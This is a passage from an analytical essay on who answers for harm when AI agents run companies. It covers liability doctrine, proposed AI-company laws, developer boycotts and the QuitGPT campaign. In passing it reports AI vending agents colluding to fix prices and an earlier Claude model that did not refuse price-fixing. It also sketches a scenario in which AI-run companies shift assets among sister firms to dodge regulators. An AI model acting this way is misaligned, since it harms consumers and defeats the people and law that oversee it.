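Most serious corporate offences require a state of mind, such as a purpose to discriminate or knowledge of inside information. A company has no mind, so the main legal doctrine, respondeat superior, uses an employee's. If a salesman knowingly cheats a customer, the law treats the company as having knowingly cheated her. But an algorithm isn't an employee and has no state of mind that a court would recognise, so the doctrine can't attribute one to the company. The doctrine still works if an employee deliberately designed the algorithm to break the law. Diamantis thinks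 that in most cases nobody did, because an algorithm that teaches itself can find a harmful method that its designers never imagined.

The vending agents that fixed prices as the "Bay Street Triumvirate" would be a hard case of this kind. If three human managers had written those e-mails, a court could treat the agreement as their employers' own. But the agents were AI, so no employee agreed to anything. Diamantis warns that this gives companies a reason to automate before anyone has properly tested the software. He proposes treating a company that replaces an employee with an algorithm as having the same state of mind as a company whose employees behave the same way, so that courts would not have to decide whether software has a mind.

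Recent British law on corporate crime still relies on companies having human managers. Since 29 June 2026, a company has been liable for a much wider range of crimes by its senior managers, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The earlier version covered only economic crimes such as fraud and money laundering. The law defines a senior manager as an individual who plays a significant role in running the organisation's activities. An AI manager is presumably not an individual, so a company that replaced its senior managers with software might escape the rule.

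### Strict liability and insurance

In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, a summary of their essay for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Horst Eidenmüller and John Armour, a law professor who co-wrote the British study of fines, predict that AI will first replace whole boards in subsidiaries with very limited tasks. For companies that AI runs completely, they suggest that regulators might assess the algorithm in advance. The company would also have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable for serious unlawful harm, meaning it would pay whether or not anyone was at fault.

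The insurance matters because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a practice earns $1m and has a one in four chance of causing $10m in damages. A rich company would expect to pay $2.5m in damages, so it would refuse. If the owners keep only $1m in the company, its expected cost falls to $250,000 and the practice becomes profitable. An insurer that had to cover the full $10m would charge at least $2.5m, which would make the practice unprofitable again.

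Armour and Eidenmüller's alternative is to make shareholders pay the company's damages in proportion to their holdings, without limit. Someone with 1% of the shares would owe $100,000 of a $10m judgment, which would give her a good reason to ask what the AI was doing.

Neither measure would help the neighbours directly, since the deliveries are lawful. But compulsory insurance would let campaigners press the insurer as well. An insurer that covered hundreds of AI-run companies might require them to answer complaints properly, because ignored complaints sometimes lead to expensive claims. Armour and Eidenmüller also worry that lawmakers will struggle to keep strict rules while jurisdictions compete for companies.

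### Companies designed for AI managers

That competition has begun. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The state is considering a trial of the Artificial Intelligence Company, a new kind of business whose legally recognised managers would be AI agents. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house. Nobody had introduced it by 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). By then James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, had asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

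Supporters argued in Fortune (2026) that a legal form would make an AI's conduct traceable and create "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. They have a point, because an injured customer could sue a named, registered company with assets that a court could seize. But the main attraction for applicants is protection from liability. According to the news site Spotlight Delaware, owners would not automatically owe the company's debts, and applicants could also ask for exemptions from state regulations. Quinn adds that many of the records applicants sent to regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. A journalist might therefore learn very little about what the owner had told the AI to do.

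Argentina's government has proposed companies that need no shareholders. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the bill still requires a person to answer for the company's debts. The president's office, the Presidencia de la Nación, defended the idea against the historian Yuval Noah Harari by saying that legal personhood lets an organisation have its own assets and gathers its legal relationships in one place. For neighbours, a person who answers only for debts is a poor substitute for an owner, because she has reason to care whether the company can pay its bills but may have no say over when it makes deliveries.

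*How to Count AIs* proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, run by AI but owned by identifiable people. A change of owner would take effect only once publicly recorded. Every valid act of the company would carry a digital certificate, so anyone harmed could trace the act to the A-corp and its owner. An owner could normally lose no more than her stake, but courts could hold her liable for more if she had left the company without enough money, mixed its assets with her own or used it to hide a fraud.

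The paper argues that holding owners responsible may not be enough, since they can't watch everything their AI does and may live abroad or have no money. The law should therefore also take the A-corp's own assets when it does harm. An AI with no money can't buy the computing it needs to run, so it has reason to avoid having to pay damages, whatever its goals are. A boycott should influence it too, because lost sales reduce its resources, as a fine does.

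The argument assumes that the AI can't move its resources elsewhere. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a paper by Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, who expect that it could. In their scenario, thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and trade in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves the assets to sister companies and sets up new companies to hold them. A boycott would be even easier to dodge, since a sister company could sell the same goods under another name.

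Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person. Campaigners couldn't influence the company by shaming a hired scapegoat, because it would already be paying her to accept the embarrassment.

### One model behind thousands of companies

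If campaigners can't reach the owner, they could try the AI model's developer. One change to the model's default behaviour could end night deliveries at every company that uses it.

The developer may also be much easier to persuade, because by conceding it would lose only the revenue from customers who leave for a more permissive model. Suppose 1,000 companies each pay a developer $20,000 a year and save $500,000 a year through night deliveries. The table shows what happens if the developer trains its model not to schedule them.

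| Companies that switch to another model | Developer's lost revenue | Companies that stop night deliveries | Loss needed to persuade the same companies one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4m | 800 | $400m |
| 50% | $10m | 500 | $250m |
| 90% | $18m | 100 | $50m |

In the top row, a campaign that threatened the developer with $5m in lost sales would succeed even if nobody there felt embarrassed.

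The bottom row may be more realistic, since a company that knew it was losing $500,000 a year would be glad to switch. Campaigners would then have to win over the rival developers as well. But many owners might never notice the loss. An owner whose AI manager doesn't schedule night deliveries won't see how much she could have saved, and few owners will compare how two models handle this. For the same reason, a developer could make its model more permissive without being noticed, which would harm the public.

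If the campaign in the top row threatened only $3m, the developer would refuse and all 1,000 companies would carry on. The neighbours of one yard couldn't threaten the developer with nearly that much. Their complaint would count only if enough other people shared it to make national news.

### Whether AI developers give way

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to delete ChatGPT, gained support at the end of February 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal a few hours later, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

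American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, according to Sensor Tower figures in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). That is the increase in uninstalls, not the share of users who left. If one user in 5,000 deleted the app on the Friday, about four in 5,000 did so on the Saturday. ChatGPT's downloads fell by 13% on the Saturday and a further 5% on the Sunday, while Claude's rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday. Claude's rise followed Anthropic's refusal as well as OpenAI's deal, so some of the new users were probably rewarding Anthropic rather than punishing OpenAI.

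By June the campaign had counted 700,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). If every pledge had come from someone who paid $20 a month and kept their word, OpenAI would have lost $168m a year. The real loss was probably much smaller, because some signers would have been using the free version and others would have changed their minds. Even so, June was a bad time for OpenAI to be unpopular, because it was considering a stock market listing, according to Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026).

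OpenAI's Pentagon deal contained limits similar to Anthropic's, but the boycott didn't produce them, because the Defense Department had agreed to them before OpenAI announced the deal. Anthropic's refusal is a more likely influence. The boycott didn't end the relationship either, since the Pentagon was reportedly asking OpenAI for more obedient AI in September. The campaigners' aims were also too varied for a single concession to satisfy them all. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* found that some objected to surveillance, while others were angry about President Trump, artists' rights or data centres' water use.

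One of QuitGPT's targets did back down. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25m to a political fund that supports Trump and another $25m to Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI rules. He and his wife had promised the group $50m. At the end of September the *New York Times* reported that he was withdrawing his support for it after an intense backlash, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. He was breaking a public promise, so this looks like a response to pressure rather than an existing plan. But Brockman chose to make the donations and made them in his own name, and it is much harder to shame one person for the default behaviour of a model that hundreds of people trained.

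Users of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, won a more limited concession. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT without notice in August 2025. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users describe spending a lot of time learning its quirks and building their work around it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts their demands into categories that include restoring the model, letting users choose which model they keep, and no longer portraying them as addicted or delusional. OpenAI soon gave the model back to paying users but later retired it anyway, so the protest only delayed a change the company was already planning.

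Companies could make the same complaint. A business that had organised its work around a permissive AI manager would object if an update made the manager stricter, and it would be paying the developer far more than someone with a $20 subscription.

Pressure from employees can lead an AI developer to adopt written rules. Google pledged not to build AI weapons so soon after employees protested in a letter that the protest is a more likely cause than any earlier plan. The company has since dropped the pledge.

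Changes in the models are the hardest to explain. Bad publicity may be why Claude Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices when Opus 5 had not refused. But developers often retrain their models, and Anthropic may already have been working on the problem.

### Hidden owners and open models

Outsiders can't press an owner they can't identify. *How to Count AIs* points out that the founder of a Delaware limited liability company has to give the state only the address of its registered office and the name and address of an agent who receives legal papers. Companies formed in the United States are now exempt from federal rules on reporting who owns them.

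Neighbours of a delivery yard can photograph the lorries, find the landlord and go to the town council. People with a complaint about a company that sells only online have no physical site to start from, and its hidden owner may have a dozen similar companies.

Pressure on the developer fails if the company uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can make its next version stricter, but it can't change or withdraw the copies that companies already have. The companies that profit most from a harmful practice would have the most reason to switch to such a model. A successful campaign against large developers could therefore improve the conduct of companies that were doing little harm without affecting the worst ones.

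Even a company with no human manager making decisions needs a bank, a payment processor and a web host, and people run all of these businesses. Hoel and Aguirre suggest using international anti-money-laundering standards to deny banking to companies without an accountable human. Campaigners could also put informal pressure on the banks. This would be a crude response to lawful conduct, though, because a bank that dropped customers whenever there was an outcry would sometimes drop the wrong ones.

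### How much force the pressure keeps

Social pressure has less effect on a sole owner than on a manager. The manager in the first worked example would turn down $5m for the company to avoid $50,000 of embarrassment, while a sole owner would turn down only $50,000 to avoid the same embarrassment.

The directors of a large company are a better target, because their names are public and they usually own few of its shares. A director who owns 0.1% of the shares and would also give up $50,000 to avoid bad press would want the company to forgo a saving of up to $50m. Embarrassment could therefore influence directors more than it did the manager, provided that they know what the AI is doing. Campaigners could write to each director by name about the night deliveries. A director who received the letter could no longer claim not to have heard of them, and the board could change the AI's instructions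 the same day.

Pressing AI developers would work better for some outsiders than for others. A national campaign against a common practice could change hundreds of companies by persuading a few developers. The neighbours of a single yard would lose the most, because no developer will retrain a model for one street, and there would no longer be a manager they could talk to at the school gate.

People other than campaigners would also press the developer. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic when the company refused to give up its limits. A trade association that wanted a more permissive model would have to persuade the same few people as the neighbours' supporters would, and its members would be the developer's paying customers.
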